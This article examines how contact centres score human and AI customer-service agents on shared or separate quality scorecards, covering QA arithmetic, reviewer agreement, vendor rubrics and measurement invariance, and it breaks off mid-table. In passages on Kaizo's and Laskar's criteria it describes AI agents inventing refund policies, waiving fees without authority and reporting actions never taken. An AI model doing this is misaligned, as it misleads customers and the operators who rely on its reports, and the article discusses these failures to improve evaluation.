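# Scoring Human and AI Customer Service Agents With the Same Rubric

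## How contact centres score a conversation

A contact centre is the department or outside company that helps an organisation's customers. The older name, call centre, dates from when nearly all of that work came by telephone. Contact centres also handle chat, email, messaging and social media. The industry calls the employees who talk to customers agents. Many centres now also use AI agents, software systems that hold the conversation themselves, and some centres grade people and software with the same quality scorecard. Companies wrote those scorecards for people, before software could handle customer calls.

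A quality scorecard, or rubric, is a weighted list of criteria that a reviewer uses to grade a customer conversation. Grading conversations and acting on the grades is called quality assurance, or QA. In the traditional form described in *Call Center QA* by Kaizo, which sells scoring software, an analyst or team leader listens to a few recorded calls per agent each week, or reads a handful of written exchanges, and fills in the scorecard. The grades feed coaching and performance reviews. Where a company has outsourced its customer service, the contractor can also show them to the client. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) notes that agents' scores directly influence their pay and promotion.

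### How the form becomes a number

Each line of a scorecard is a question with a fixed set of answers, each worth a set number of points. Google Cloud's *Quality AI basics*, part of the manual for one scoring product, defines the score as the points a conversation earned divided by the most it could have earned, leaving out any question that did not apply. If a scorecard has ten yes/no questions worth one point each, a conversation with seven yeses, two noes and one "not applicable" scores 7 out of 9, or 78%.

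Some criteria are automatic fails, meaning that an agent who misses one scores zero for the whole conversation, whatever points they earned elsewhere. The usual example is skipping an identity check, because this can give an impostor access to a customer's account.

Real forms vary a lot. IBM's North American help desk used 31 questions, as Zweig, Siohan and colleagues report in *Automated Quality Monitoring for Call Centers Using Speech and NLP Technologies* (2006). Kaizo suggests four weighted groups, with 35% for resolution, 25% each for compliance and communication, and 15% for efficiency. The 100-point scorecard below is invented but close enough to real ones to serve as a running example.

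| Line (invented scorecard) | Points | The human failing behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and closing | 10 | A bored or hurried agent opens coldly, or hangs up without asking whether the customer needs anything else |
| Identity check (automatic fail) | 15 | An agent skips the security questions to save time, or because the caller sounds genuine |
| Courtesy and empathy | 20 | Patience runs out late in a shift, or after an abusive call |
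| Script and record-keeping | 15 | An agent forgets a compulsory statement, or leaves notes too thin for the next colleague |
| Correct information | 20 | An agent half-remembers a policy, or never saw the update, and guesses |
| Problem resolved | 20 | An agent gets rid of a hard case by transferring it or closing it early |

Suppose a customer calls only to ask about opening hours, so the identity check does not apply and its 15 points are left out of the total. The agent answers well but neglects the record, which loses 15 points. The score is 70 out of 85, or 82%. On a call that needed the identity check and got it, the same lapse leaves 85 out of 100. The missing record therefore lowers the score more on the simpler call, which is an unintended effect of the arithmetic.

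A reviewer cannot judge every line of a scorecard by listening to the call. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) sorts some sample questions by what it takes to answer them. A reviewer can judge courtesy, use of the script and understanding of the request from the recording. To judge whether the agent documented the case accurately or gave the right solution, the reviewer has to check other systems or know the company's policy well. On the invented scorecard, the last two lines and part of the script and record-keeping line need this extra information, and together they account for nearly half of the points.

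Reviewers also grade differently from one another, and centres try to limit this with calibration sessions. In Kaizo's version, everyone scores the same two or three conversations alone. The group then compares grades, discusses only the criteria on which people differed, and rewords those criteria. According to Kaizo, teams tend to skip the rewording and so have the same disagreement the next quarter. Afterwards, a team leader coaches the agent by going through the conversations that lost points, then checks after 30, 60 and 90 days whether the scores have changed. Kaizo puts the usual target at around 85 to 90% or above and treats anything lower as a reason to coach.

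### From a handful of calls to all of them

Zweig and colleagues estimated that monitoring a call at least doubles its cost, because the company pays one person to take it and another to evaluate it. By their estimate, centres typically scored only a fraction of one percent of calls as a result. Later estimates from Kaizo and from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues are looser, both putting manual review at under 5% of contacts. Centres often review between 2 and 10 contacts per agent each month, according to Danieli, Balamurali and colleagues in *Summarizing Behaviour*.

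A reviewer who hears five of an agent's calls a month will usually miss rare faults. If the agent skips the identity check on one call in fifty, the reviewer has about a one in ten chance of catching it that month. If the reviewer does catch it, the call scores zero and the agent's average for the month drops by roughly a fifth, even though the agent is working no differently from the month before.

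In 2006, the IBM group built a system to select calls for human review. It transcribed every call by speech recognition and answered 21 of the 31 questions by searching for set phrases such as "thank you for calling". It combined the result with a statistical model that detected signs of trouble, such as hesitations and long silences, then ranked the calls from worst to best. Reviewers who started with the worst-ranked calls could find about three times as many bad calls as they would by random sampling. Park went further and built a separate classifier for each question on an automotive company's form. Park's system sorted calls into good and bad with 72.7% accuracy, only slightly above the 70% of training calls that human reviewers had rated as good. Neither system was much use for judging questions such as whether the agent took ownership of the problem.

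Large language models can at least attempt such questions as written. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade a conversation against a scorecard. It reads the transcript and a question in ordinary words, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and returns an answer. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested 22 models on 1,036 yes/no quality questions about 187 real calls from Dialpad, a telephone software company. The best model matched the stored answer 88% of the time. Across the study's classification tasks, models rented over the internet cost between $0.09 and $1.73 per thousand requests. At one request per line, scoring a million contacts on the six-line scorecard would cost roughly $540 to $10,400, so a centre has little financial reason left to score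 only a sample.

The 88% is an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody documented how the stored answers were produced, so a mismatch may be the model's mistake or the original grader's. LLM judges also have biases, and scoring every call does not average them out.

### The numbers beside the scorecard

Contact centres also track several measures that don't need a reviewer. These suit different management problems, and only some were meant to assess individual agents.

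Handle time is the time one contact takes, including hold time and follow-up work. Planners need it to decide how many people to put on a shift. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) gives the basic relation: the load R equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average service time E[S], or R = λ × E[S]. Five calls a minute at six minutes each make a load of 30, enough to keep 30 agents busy without a pause. Calls arrive unevenly, so planners add a margin that grows with the square root of the load:

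N = R + β√R

Here N is the number of agents. The manager chooses β, and a higher β means shorter queues. With β at 1, the centre in the example needs 36 agents, or 30 if the average call falls to five minutes.

That saving is why managers care so much about a minute. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models a call centre for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, estimates how much handle time would have to fall at different staffing levels. With no new staff, the agency would have to cut handle time by 75%, or lengthen the interval between eligibility reviews to a year, to reach the target level of service. With 50 more people, a 50% cut in handle time would be enough. The need for shorter calls can easily lead managers to hurry individual agents. *Telephone Access Management in Primary Care*, a comparison of six sites in the US veterans' health system, found that one aimed to finish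 each call within two and a half minutes.

First-contact resolution is the share of problems that the centre solves without the customer having to contact it again. It helps centres manage repeat demand, because every unsolved problem is likely to lead to another call and raise the arrival rate, λ. However, it measures the whole operation more than the agent. For example, a customer may call again because the billing system repeated its error, regardless of what the agent did.

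Containment rate is the share of contacts that end inside an automated system without reaching a human, so a human agent cannot have one. It measures how much work a phone menu or chatbot has kept away from paid staff, but not whether the customer got an answer, since somebody who gives up and leaves also counts as contained. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses a stricter version called self-service rate. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of support needs that automated or self-serve channels resolve without escalation to a human.

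The remaining two measures come from customers. The customer satisfaction score is the average answer to a short survey after a contact, generally on a scale of 1 to 5, and it helps a company manage customers' experience of its service. Net Promoter Score measures loyalty to the company. Customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company on a scale of 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. In the transactional version, customers get the question right after a support contact, but they may still rate the company rather than that conversation. For example, a caller who is angry about a fee can give a low score even if the agent explained the fee well.

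### Whether reviewers agree with each other

If two reviewers grade the same call differently, the score depends partly on who reviewed it. In 2016, Danieli and colleagues measured how closely eight QA supervisors agreed. Five supervisors graded the same 300 Italian calls to a computer help desk, and the other three graded the same 288 French calls to the Paris public transport authority. They marked each criterion pass, fail or not applicable, using forms modelled on those in actual use. The researchers then computed Fleiss' kappa for each criterion, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

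| Criterion | Kappa, French calls | Kappa, Italian calls (second batch) |
|---|---|---|
| Respects the opening procedure | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Follows the closing script | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Is polite and proactive | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Gives information clearly and completely | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Handles objections reassuringly | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Listens actively and asks relevant questions | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Uses positive words | −0.13 | 0.15 |

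The supervisors agreed best on set procedures, with politeness not far behind. On listening and reassurance they hardly agreed at all.

The way kappa is calculated explains part of this. When nearly every call passes, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, and a few stray fails can push kappa towards zero. By majority vote, 268 of the 288 French calls passed on active listening and only 11 failed, so the 0.08 may understate how well the supervisors agreed. This doesn't explain the result for positive words, where the majority verdicts were 154 pass, 67 fail and 67 not applicable, and agreement was still worse than chance. Danieli and colleagues attribute some of the low figures to questions that combine several things, such as listening and asking good questions, and suggest splitting them. The courtesy and empathy line on the invented scorecard, worth 20 points, is also a combined question.

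Individual graders were much more consistent. Two people each re-marked 60 calls without seeing their earlier grades, and the correlation between first and second marking was 0.93 for calls they had graded within about 40 days and 0.80 for calls up to 90 days old. Giving the same grade twice is fairly easy, though, when so many of the grades are passes. Together, the two results suggest that supervisors have settled standards that differ from person to person. If so, an agent with a strict reviewer would score lower month after month, and grading more calls would not correct this.

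Danieli and colleagues also noticed that supervisors could agree that a call had gone badly and still fail it on different lines of the scorecard. The overall verdict may well be more dependable than the reasons for it, which matters for coaching because the agent has to work on those reasons.

Few other studies measure how much human graders differ. In *Assessing the Usage and Usability of a Mental Health Advice Telephone Service*, health workers in Uganda rated advice-line calls, and the raters' average marks ranged from 3.84 to 4.66 out of 5. Some of that gap could come from the calls themselves if the raters heard different ones. Zweig and colleagues had no calls scored by two people, so they could compare their system with a human grader but not human graders with each other.

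### Whether the scores track what customers think

Here the evidence is thinner, and most of the figures come from consultancies that sell a remedy. They do point the same way.

Quality scores tend to bunch near the top, and scores that barely vary cannot track anything closely. In *Call Monitoring Isn't Enough*, a trade magazine article, Monger writes that most scores in most centres are probably 92 or higher out of 100. The supervisors in the Italian and French study also hardly ever gave a fail.

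COPC Inc.'s *Linking Quality Results to Actual Business Outcomes* describes a financial services company whose own reviewers reported an overall quality score of 89%, while only 63% of its customers gave the top satisfaction rating. The reviewers put first-contact resolution at 96%, compared with 71% in customer surveys. COPC, a consultancy, rewrote the scoring form to make what mattered most to customers, the business and the regulator critical items, then graded a fresh sample. Overall quality fell to 15%. The customer-related score was 56% and resolution was 68%, both much closer to what customers had reported.

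Much of the gap in resolution probably comes from a change in what the reviewers were grading. The old form looked at the call from the agent's side, while the new one counted a problem as unresolved if it stayed unresolved for any reason, including ones outside the agent's control. The closer match does not prove COPC's conclusion that quality scores could now predict satisfaction. Two averages can be close even when the high scores and the satisfied customers belong to different calls, and the case study gives no call-by-call comparison.

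In *What Supervisors Don't Know*, an undated article from the polling and consulting firm Gallup, Phelps compares individual agents. Supervisors and customers both rated 42 agents in a banking call centre, and the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The three agents customers liked best all had supervisor ratings well below average, and the customers' top choice was more than one standard deviation below. These were general performance ratings from a single centre, not scorecard grades, and Phelps gives no correlation coefficient. Still, a supervisor who could recognise good service would probably not rate the customers' favourites so low. Phelps argues that only the customer can say whether the tone was right.

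Some lines on the form may reflect customers' views better than others. SSON's *Aligning the Customer Experience in an Outsourced Call Center Environment*, a practitioner's analysis, found little correlation between the items on quality forms and those on customer surveys, though the grade for the agent's knowledge tended to correlate better. This fits a survey of 5,851 call-centre customers by Garcia and colleagues, which *Exercise, character strengths, well-being, and learning climate in the prediction of performance* summarises as finding that the information customers received and the way agents treated them were the dominant factors in satisfaction. The 20 points for correct information are therefore probably justified. Courtesy and empathy, also worth 20 points, matter just as much to customers, but scoring them involves the kind of judgement on which the supervisors in Danieli's study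 could not agree.

Operational measures are also an unreliable substitute for customers' own ratings. In the veterans' health study, a site's reported performance on the compulsory measures, such as answering within 30 seconds and keeping abandoned calls below 5%, was unrelated to patients' ratings of their access to care. Only two of the six sites collected data on callers' opinions of the telephone service.

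A perfect match between review scores and customer ratings would not be desirable, though. The identity check and the script and record-keeping line are worth 30 points together, and they mostly protect the company and its other customers. The person on the phone may find them a nuisance. A caller who cannot pass the security questions and gets no help will probably rate the agent 1 out of 5, but the reviewer should still award all 15 points for the check.

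## One scorecard, two, or a shared core

When AI agents handle some of a contact centre's conversations, its managers have to decide which criteria to grade the AI agents on. They can use the existing staff scorecard, write a separate one for the AI agents, or keep some criteria in common and add others for each group. Most published advice comes from companies that sell scoring software, AI agents or both, and it tends to suit their products.

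### The same standard whoever answers

One argument for a single scorecard is that a customer asking a bank about a missing payment needs the same correct answer from a person as from a program, and often can't choose which of them replies. Svizzero (2025), in *Quality score*, argues that customers don't want the level of service to change just because they are chatting with an AI agent. Svizzero works for Zendesk, which sells AI agents and a tool that scores every conversation, human or AI. Calabrio, which sells software for managing contact-centre staff and analysing conversations, likewise calls for a quality strategy that "applies equally to both human and AI agents" in its *Omni Agent Performance Scorecard Templates*.

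A common list should also let managers compare AI agents with human ones, and Zendesk offers its score for that purpose. In Koehl's *Redefining QA* (2025), Observe.AI promises "one evaluation engine, one set of standards". The company sells voice and chat agents as well as the software that grades them.

A separate scorecard for AI agents may also be too lenient. A company that has spent heavily on an AI agent wants it to look good, and whoever writes the scorecard can leave out the criteria it would fail. Cyara, which sells testing and monitoring of AI agents, offers to grade every live call against the client's own policies rather than the vendor's. It compares AI agents to people who need supervision rather than software that a company approves once. The platform it launched in November 2026 also covers human agents, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust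 Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality* (2026). Cyara works with AI agents from more than 55 vendors, according to CMSWire's *Proving AI Agents are Ready for Customers*, so it has little reason to favour any one of them, though it does have a reason to persuade companies that AI agents need monitoring.

COPC, the consultancy whose client's quality score fell from 89% to 15%, has written the principle into the management standard it uses to certify contact centres. *Key Updates at a glance*, COPC's summary of Release 8.0, says AI systems must meet the same training and verification requirements as staff. A centre must also take people or technology that make frequent errors off customer contacts until somebody has dealt with the cause. Campbell (2026), in *The COPC CX Standard, Release 8.0*, presents this as the end of managing bots and live agents differently. COPC sells the training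 and the certification, and its *Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions* says all certifications will use the new release from January 2027. However, the standard lets each centre choose its own metrics as long as they serve the intended purpose, so a centre could probably comply with different scorecards for staff and AI.

Observe.AI's single standard has a different problem, because parts of it only make sense for software. One criterion is "tool integration quality", meaning how well the agent works with the company's other systems. A human agent's score on this would depend largely on the software their employer supplied. Koehl also writes that the system updates the rubric automatically whenever a company changes its agent configurations. Because human agents are scored on the same rubric, a technical change to the AI agent could change what their employer expects of them.

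### Calabrio's two lists

Calabrio's booklet *Omni Agent Quality Scorecard Templates* recommends applying "the same quality lens" to human and AI agents, but it provides separate lists for humans and AI agents in each of ten industries.

The lists for human agents vary a good deal, but they mostly follow a phone call from greeting to closing. The one for help desks has 25 items, including sounding excited to help and reading training documents in quiet moments. The lists for AI agents are nearly uniform, each with five 20-point sections: context handling, customer effort, customer frustration, language and tone, and resolution outcome. No item appears unchanged in both the human and AI lists for banking.

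| Subject | Calabrio's banking list for people | Calabrio's banking list for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verifies the customer by PIN or security questions | No check; credit for using earlier details without verifying again, and for sparing the customer from repeating identity details |
| Fraud | Flags the account and takes the right action | Adapts its tone to a stressful situation such as fraud |
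| Credit decisions | Doesn't hint at whether the customer will qualify | Makes clear any uncertainty about price or eligibility |
| Information | Is complete and accurate | Is accurate and compliant |
| Resolution | Resolves the issue efficiently and effectively | Keeps transfers to a banker or specialist to a minimum |
| Feelings | Uses the customer's name and expresses gratitude | Reassures the customer and doesn't dismiss complaints |
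| Sales | Recommends other products | No line |
| Ending | Summarises, emails a confirmation and says thank you | Sets clear expectations for what happens next |

The missing identity check matters most. An AI agent could get full marks on the banking list without ever finding out who it was talking to, and a common standard is supposed to prevent that kind of leniency. Calabrio may assume that an app login or phone menu has already identified the customer, since the line about using earlier details mentions avoiding "re-verification", but nobody using the list would notice if that earlier step had failed. The gap is wider in the government templates, where verification is worth 35 of the 100 points for a person and has no line for an AI agent.

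Some of the AI lines would also produce odd scores. One covers whether the customer expressed concern about account access, fraud, fees or financial decisions. As printed, "yes" earns full marks and "no" earns nothing, so an AI agent would lose points when the customer expressed no such concern, unless the reviewer chose "not applicable". The line about transfers is riskier, because an AI agent earns credit for not transferring a customer who may need a banker.

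The totals from Calabrio's two lists aren't comparable, because a banker and an AI agent who both score 90 have done well at different tasks. Calabrio could reply that the lens is the same, since both lists deal with accuracy, compliance, effort, experience and resolution, and those are reasonable aims to share. Calabrio also cites a figure that 85.6% of contact centres have humans and AI working together. Metrigy's *AI vs. Human Agents* gives the same figure, from the research firm's survey of 656 companies, where opinions varied on whether humans or AI do better at particular tasks. The figure shows that many companies have to choose a scorecard, but it isn't evidence for choosing any particular one.

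### A scorecard for the ways software fails

Kaizo, which makes scoring software, wants a separate scorecard for AI agents. Its paper *The AI Agent Scorecard* argues that companies built their existing scorecards around the ways people fail, and that software fails differently. A person under pressure may be curt. An AI agent almost never is, so grading it on warmth mostly measures how someone configured it. But it can state an invented refund policy with complete confidence, which people don't usually do.

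On the hypothetical scorecard from earlier, an AI agent could greet the customer well, check identity, sound kind, keep a perfect record and then promise a refund the company does not offer. It would lose the 20 points for correct information but still score 80 if the reviewer believed the customer's problem was solved. That is only a little under Kaizo's usual target for people. The existing lines can therefore catch an invented policy, contrary to what Kaizo implies, but they deduct too few points for it.

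An AI agent acting outside its remit is harder to catch. If it waives a fee without authority, it has solved the customer's problem, and the invented scorecard has no line for authority. The scorecard can even penalize correct escalation, where an agent transfers a customer to someone better placed to help. Its resolution line is meant to stop staff from passing on hard cases, but applied strictly, it would take 20 points from an AI agent that correctly sent a suicidal caller to a person.

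Kaizo therefore adds lines for escalation, scope, invented policy, the truth of every factual claim, admitting uncertainty, and handling sensitive requests such as those involving fraud or self-harm. It explains why people rarely fail each one, for example because they hedge when unsure, but gives no figures. Human agents do guess, which is why ordinary scorecards have a line for correct information. Kaizo lists accuracy both among the criteria specific to AI agents and among those that stay the same, and says it should count for far more when an AI agent is answering.

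Researchers who evaluate AI agents have arrived at similar criteria. In the test that Laskar and colleagues describe, an LLM judge sees the conversation, the company's instructions and a log of what the AI agent did in other systems. A conversation passes if it meets three conditions:

- the agent completed the task, transferred the customer appropriately or correctly recognised that the request was out of scope;
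- the judge rated its adherence to the set procedure at least 4 out of 5;
- the judge found no hallucinated action, such as a refund the agent reported but never made.

The judge also rates communication from 1 to 5, but that rating does not affect whether the AI agent passes. An agent could communicate very badly and still pass, which would be strange on any scorecard written for people.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tells its judge not to mark an AI agent down on procedure or tool use for missing a fact that never appeared in the agent's instructions or in the systems it consulted. The invented scorecard has no similar rule for an employee who never saw a policy update.

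Kaizo also recommends scoring every AI conversation. It argues that one weakness in an AI agent's instructions can cause the same error hundreds of times, and that a 2% sample will usually miss the pattern. This slightly overstates the problem, because if the error occurs 200 times, a random 2% sample will contain about four cases, though a reviewer may not connect them. Kaizo also advises against letting the company that sold an AI agent grade it, because that company has a motive to score its own product leniently. The advice is sensible, but it also favors Kaizo, which sells no AI agents, over competitors such as Zendesk and Observe.AI, which do.

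### Common lines with additions for each

Intercom, which sells customer service software and an AI agent, tries to compare human and AI agents while accounting for their differences. Its *Run One QA System Across AI and Human Support Conversations* sets out four criteria for both and a few that apply to only one. Kaizo presents its list as a separate scorecard, but the criteria divide in much the same way.

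| | Intercom | Kaizo |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI agents | Accurate answers; compliance with policy; problem solved; clear communication | Correct and complete information; problem solved; treatment suited to the customer's situation; no needless effort for the customer |
| People only | Rapport; calming angry customers | Warmth of tone; initiative; following a memorised script; personal development |
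| AI agents only | Accuracy of knowledge sources; transferring at the right moment | Truth of every claim; no invented policy; staying in scope; safe escalation; admitting uncertainty; handling sensitive requests |

Intercom and Kaizo agree on accuracy and resolution, and nearly agree on how the agent should treat the customer. They differ on following policy, which Intercom grades for both human and AI agents but Kaizo treats mainly as a problem for AI. Intercom's approach seems better, since a human agent can also promise a refund that the rules forbid.

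Intercom's strongest claim is that a shared scorecard makes quality scores "directly comparable", so a manager can check whether the AI agent is more accurate than the staff on billing questions. It warns that separate scorecards make this comparison impossible. The claim is plausible for scores on individual criteria but not for total scores, because Intercom allows some criteria, such as empathy, to carry a different weight for people. Suppose a person and an AI agent both earn 80% of the points for accuracy and full marks for everything else. If accuracy carries 20 of the 100 points for the person and 50 for the AI agent, their totals are 96 and 90, although they performed identically.

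The way a centre chooses conversations for review can distort the comparison on even a single scorecard line. Intercom suggests reviewing all AI conversations and at least 20% of human ones, and warns managers to adjust for this difference before comparing. If the AI agent and the staff each handle 1,000 conversations and get 50 wrong, reviewers will find all 50 of the AI agent's failures but only about ten of the staff's in a random 20% sample. Dividing by the number of conversations reviewed gives a failure rate of 5% for both. This adjustment fails if reviewers have concentrated on new employees or on staff handling unfamiliar topics, as Intercom recommends for coaching. A fair comparison uses only the random samples, which Intercom also tells managers to collect.

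Intercom also says that, to be fair, managers should not hold people to the speed of software, or software to human standards of empathy. It points out that the remedies differ, since correcting a help article can improve every later AI conversation on a topic, while coaching improves one person's work. Intercom sees this as a reason to track both in one system, so that managers can decide where to spend their effort.

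Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* also starts from the premise that every agent, human or AI, has to understand the customer, reason about what to do and respond well. But Microsoft, which sells contact-centre software, proposes a composite score for AI agents only. Its measures include speech-recognition errors and how often the agent makes things up.

Microsoft also draws on a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* study of more than 1,400 service representatives. Those who took charge and told customers what to do got better results than those who led with sympathy, including on customer satisfaction. Only 2% of managers said they would prefer to hire the take-charge type, compared with 42% for the sympathetic type. If managers overrate sympathy when hiring, they may also give it too much weight in the scorecards they write for staff. A centre that removed warmth from only the AI scorecard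 would then still be overrating it in people.

### Standards bodies

Standards organisations, which don't sell scoring software, have not settled the question either. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a single standard for contact centres, which covers both human-assisted and automated interactions, according to its *Contact centres* (2026). That wording comes from the 2017 edition, which predates today's AI agents. ISO approved a project to revise the standard in April 2026.

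The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has by contrast written standards for AI customer service alone. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for AI-enabled automated customer service systems*, one that it approved in the same month covers how such systems should work, including how they transfer conversations to people and how operators should check the accuracy of their answers. ITU's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods of intelligence levels of intelligent customer service* sets out an older method for assessing a system's basic functions, core AI technology, maturity and service experience.

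The two approaches are compatible because ISO's standard covers how an organisation runs its service, while the ITU's standards cover the technology. A company could follow both and still grade conversations on one scorecard, two, or a partly shared one.

### The facts in dispute

A scorecard line shared by people and AI agents gives a fair comparison only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that a person and an AI agent of equal true quality can expect the same score. Courtesy may not meet this condition, because it takes effort from a person at the end of a shift but, if Kaizo is right, is largely a setting in software.

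A fair scorecard item can still mislead if the AI agent gets the password resets and the staff get the disputes. Gupta and colleagues explain that Nubank, the Brazilian bank, measures transactional Net Promoter Score separately for AI agents and human experts. This avoids averaging two groups of customers together, but it doesn't make the groups alike.

People and software may also respond differently once a scorecard item becomes a target. An employee under pressure to transfer fewer customers might learn to solve more problems, or might keep cases that should go to a specialist. Developers can change an AI agent's instructions and alter its behaviour in every conversation at once, for better or worse.

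Vendors who offer a single automated score also rely on the LLM judge to treat human and AI agents alike. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues tested whether such judges grade human agents fairly, which is a separate question from whether they favour AI agents over human ones.

The remaining dispute is over how a common standard affects employees, who, unlike AI agents, can lose pay over a low score. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026), union representatives said that AI scores for sentiment can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers in British call centres described unexplained drops in their scores and feared losing points for their tone or accent, and they were not allowed to see the scoring criteria.

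## Whether a criterion measures the same thing in a person and a machine

If a person and an AI agent both score 19 out of 20 for courtesy, a manager will naturally assume that they are equally good at that part of the job. The assumption is safe only if the courtesy line has measurement invariance, so that equal quality earns people and software the same expected score:

E[S | Q, human] = E[S | Q, AI]

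S is the score and Q is true quality, so the left-hand side is the average score of human agents whose quality is Q. The equation has to hold at every level of quality.

### How one line can spoil the comparison

The idea comes from psychological testing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a stricter definition, in which the whole distribution of scores has to match and not just the average. They also describe a simple model of a single test item. With Q standing for true quality, it is

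X = α + λQ + ε

X is the score on the item, α is the part of the score that doesn't depend on quality, λ is how much the score rises for each unit of quality, and ε is random error. If α differs between people and AI agents, one group scores higher by a fixed amount for the same quality. If λ differs, a manager learns more from the same score about one group than about the other.

Courtesy scores may well differ between people and AI agents, both in their baseline and in how much they rise with quality. Suppose quality, Q, runs from 0 to 10 and human agents average 5 + 1.5Q points for courtesy, so that a weak agent with a quality of 4 gets 11 and a good one with a quality of 8 gets 17. Suppose also that every AI agent gets 19 because its developers told it to be polite. An AI agent then scores eight points more than a person of the same quality if both are weak, and two points more if both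 are good. A manager used to grading people would take a 19 to mean a quality above 9, when it could be 4.

When a criterion doesn't measure the same thing in two groups, test designers call it differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines this as a systematic difference in the chance of getting an item right between people of equal ability from different groups. A scorecard total is a sum, so one criterion with this problem is enough to distort it.

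### How 87 can be worse than 82

Suppose a human agent and an AI agent handle the same kinds of calls for a month, and a reviewer grades both on the invented scorecard. In practice, the two often handle different kinds of calls. The figures below are average points. Neither agent skips an identity check, so no call scores zero, but the human agent sometimes loses a point for doing the check untidily.

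| Line (invented scorecard) | Available | Human agent | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and closing | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Identity check | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Courtesy and empathy | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Script and record-keeping | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Correct information | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Problem resolved | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | **100** | **82** | **87** |

The AI agent wins by five points. It scores 11 points more than the person on the first four lines but 6 fewer on the last two, correct information and resolution, where it gets 28 of the 40 points and the person gets 34. If the company gave those two lines more than 55% of the points instead of 40%, and scaled the others down in proportion, the person would win. The ranking therefore depends on weights chosen when only people were being graded.

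Giving heavy weight to routine criteria may have done little harm while the agents were all human. Someone who still greets the fortieth caller of the day properly, reads out the compulsory statement and writes full notes is making an effort, and probably also looks up the refund policy instead of guessing. Scores on the routine criteria are therefore some evidence of how well a person does on the harder ones. The routine criteria are also easier to judge from a recording.

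An AI agent doesn't tire, so the same instructions produce a good greeting on the first call and on the ten-thousandth. A good greeting is therefore almost no evidence that the refund policy in the agent's knowledge base is up to date. The same is true of following a script, and largely true of courtesy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that raters judged AI-written replies to patients more empathic than doctors' replies by about one standard deviation. It attributes the difference to time pressure and emotional exhaustion, which can limit a doctor but not a model.

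Routine work plausibly shows diligence in people, but this is an assumption. A centre could test it by checking whether the staff who keep the best records also give the fewest wrong answers. If they don't, the rubric's lines on routine work are poor evidence about people too.

Even the rubric lines about substance can favour software, depending on how the company words them. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues reproduce contact-centre criteria under which an issue counts as resolved if the agent provides a resolution and the customer acknowledges it before the call ends. An "okay" or "thanks" is enough. A customer who is falsely promised a refund will probably say thanks. A human agent who bluffs can pass the same way, but Kaizo argues that people tend to hedge when unsure, and hedging gives the customer a reason to ask again. If that is right, the AI agent's 14 points for resolution may be too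 generous.

### Giving human tests to language models

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests made for people. As an example, they gave GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. Agreeing with one of its statements, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", is supposed to indicate open-mindedness. The statement's loading on open-mindedness, the λ in the model above, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4.

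The researchers also had to leave 18 of the 60 items out of the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. If an agent always gets the same score on a rubric line, that line can't separate its good conversations from its bad ones. The AI agent's full marks for greeting and script in the invented example have the same problem.

One objection to the experiment by Sühr and colleagues is that personality is a strange thing to look for in software, whereas an AI agent clearly can give a right or wrong answer about a refund. The experiment also used a 2023 model and treated repeated runs of it as if they were a population of people, a choice the researchers themselves call disputable. Their conclusion therefore seems too broad for a rubric line such as correct information, where a reviewer can compare the answer with the policy. It applies better to lines that infer an attitude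 from behaviour, such as taking ownership or listening actively.

The group's earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), is more moderate. It accepts that human tests could be useful where models behave enough like people, if researchers establish the similarity case by case. It also notes that these tests are meant to distinguish people from one another. Quality scorecards have the same purpose, since companies wrote them to find weaker staff.

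A manager mostly wants a score to predict how the agent will behave on calls that nobody reviewed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined this kind of prediction using questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues' summary, the tests did not carry over to language models because the scores did not correspond to the models' behaviour in related tasks.

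Sühr and colleagues accept that a test can rank AI models reliably without measuring any human trait, though they add that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. By that reasoning, a scorecard might still show which of two versions of an AI agent is better, even if it can't rank either one against human staff.

### Sales calls scored blind

Few studies have graded people and an AI agent on the same phone calls using the same form. Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025), in *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, did so at Amity, the company that built the agent. They sampled about 1,000 recorded sales calls, studied the best ones, and used what they learned to write instructions for a language model that could speak on the phone.

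The team and the client's sales trainers then drew up a scorecard of 22 criteria, each marked from 1 to 5. An actor played three customers from a script, one cooperative, one sceptical about the price and one annoyed. Each customer spoke once to a human agent and once to the AI agent. Seven experienced evaluators, who had not helped to build the system, scored the anonymised recordings in random order.

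| Group of criteria | First result for the AI agent |
|---|---|
| Introduction | About level with the human agents |
| Product communication | About level |
| Sales drive | Behind |
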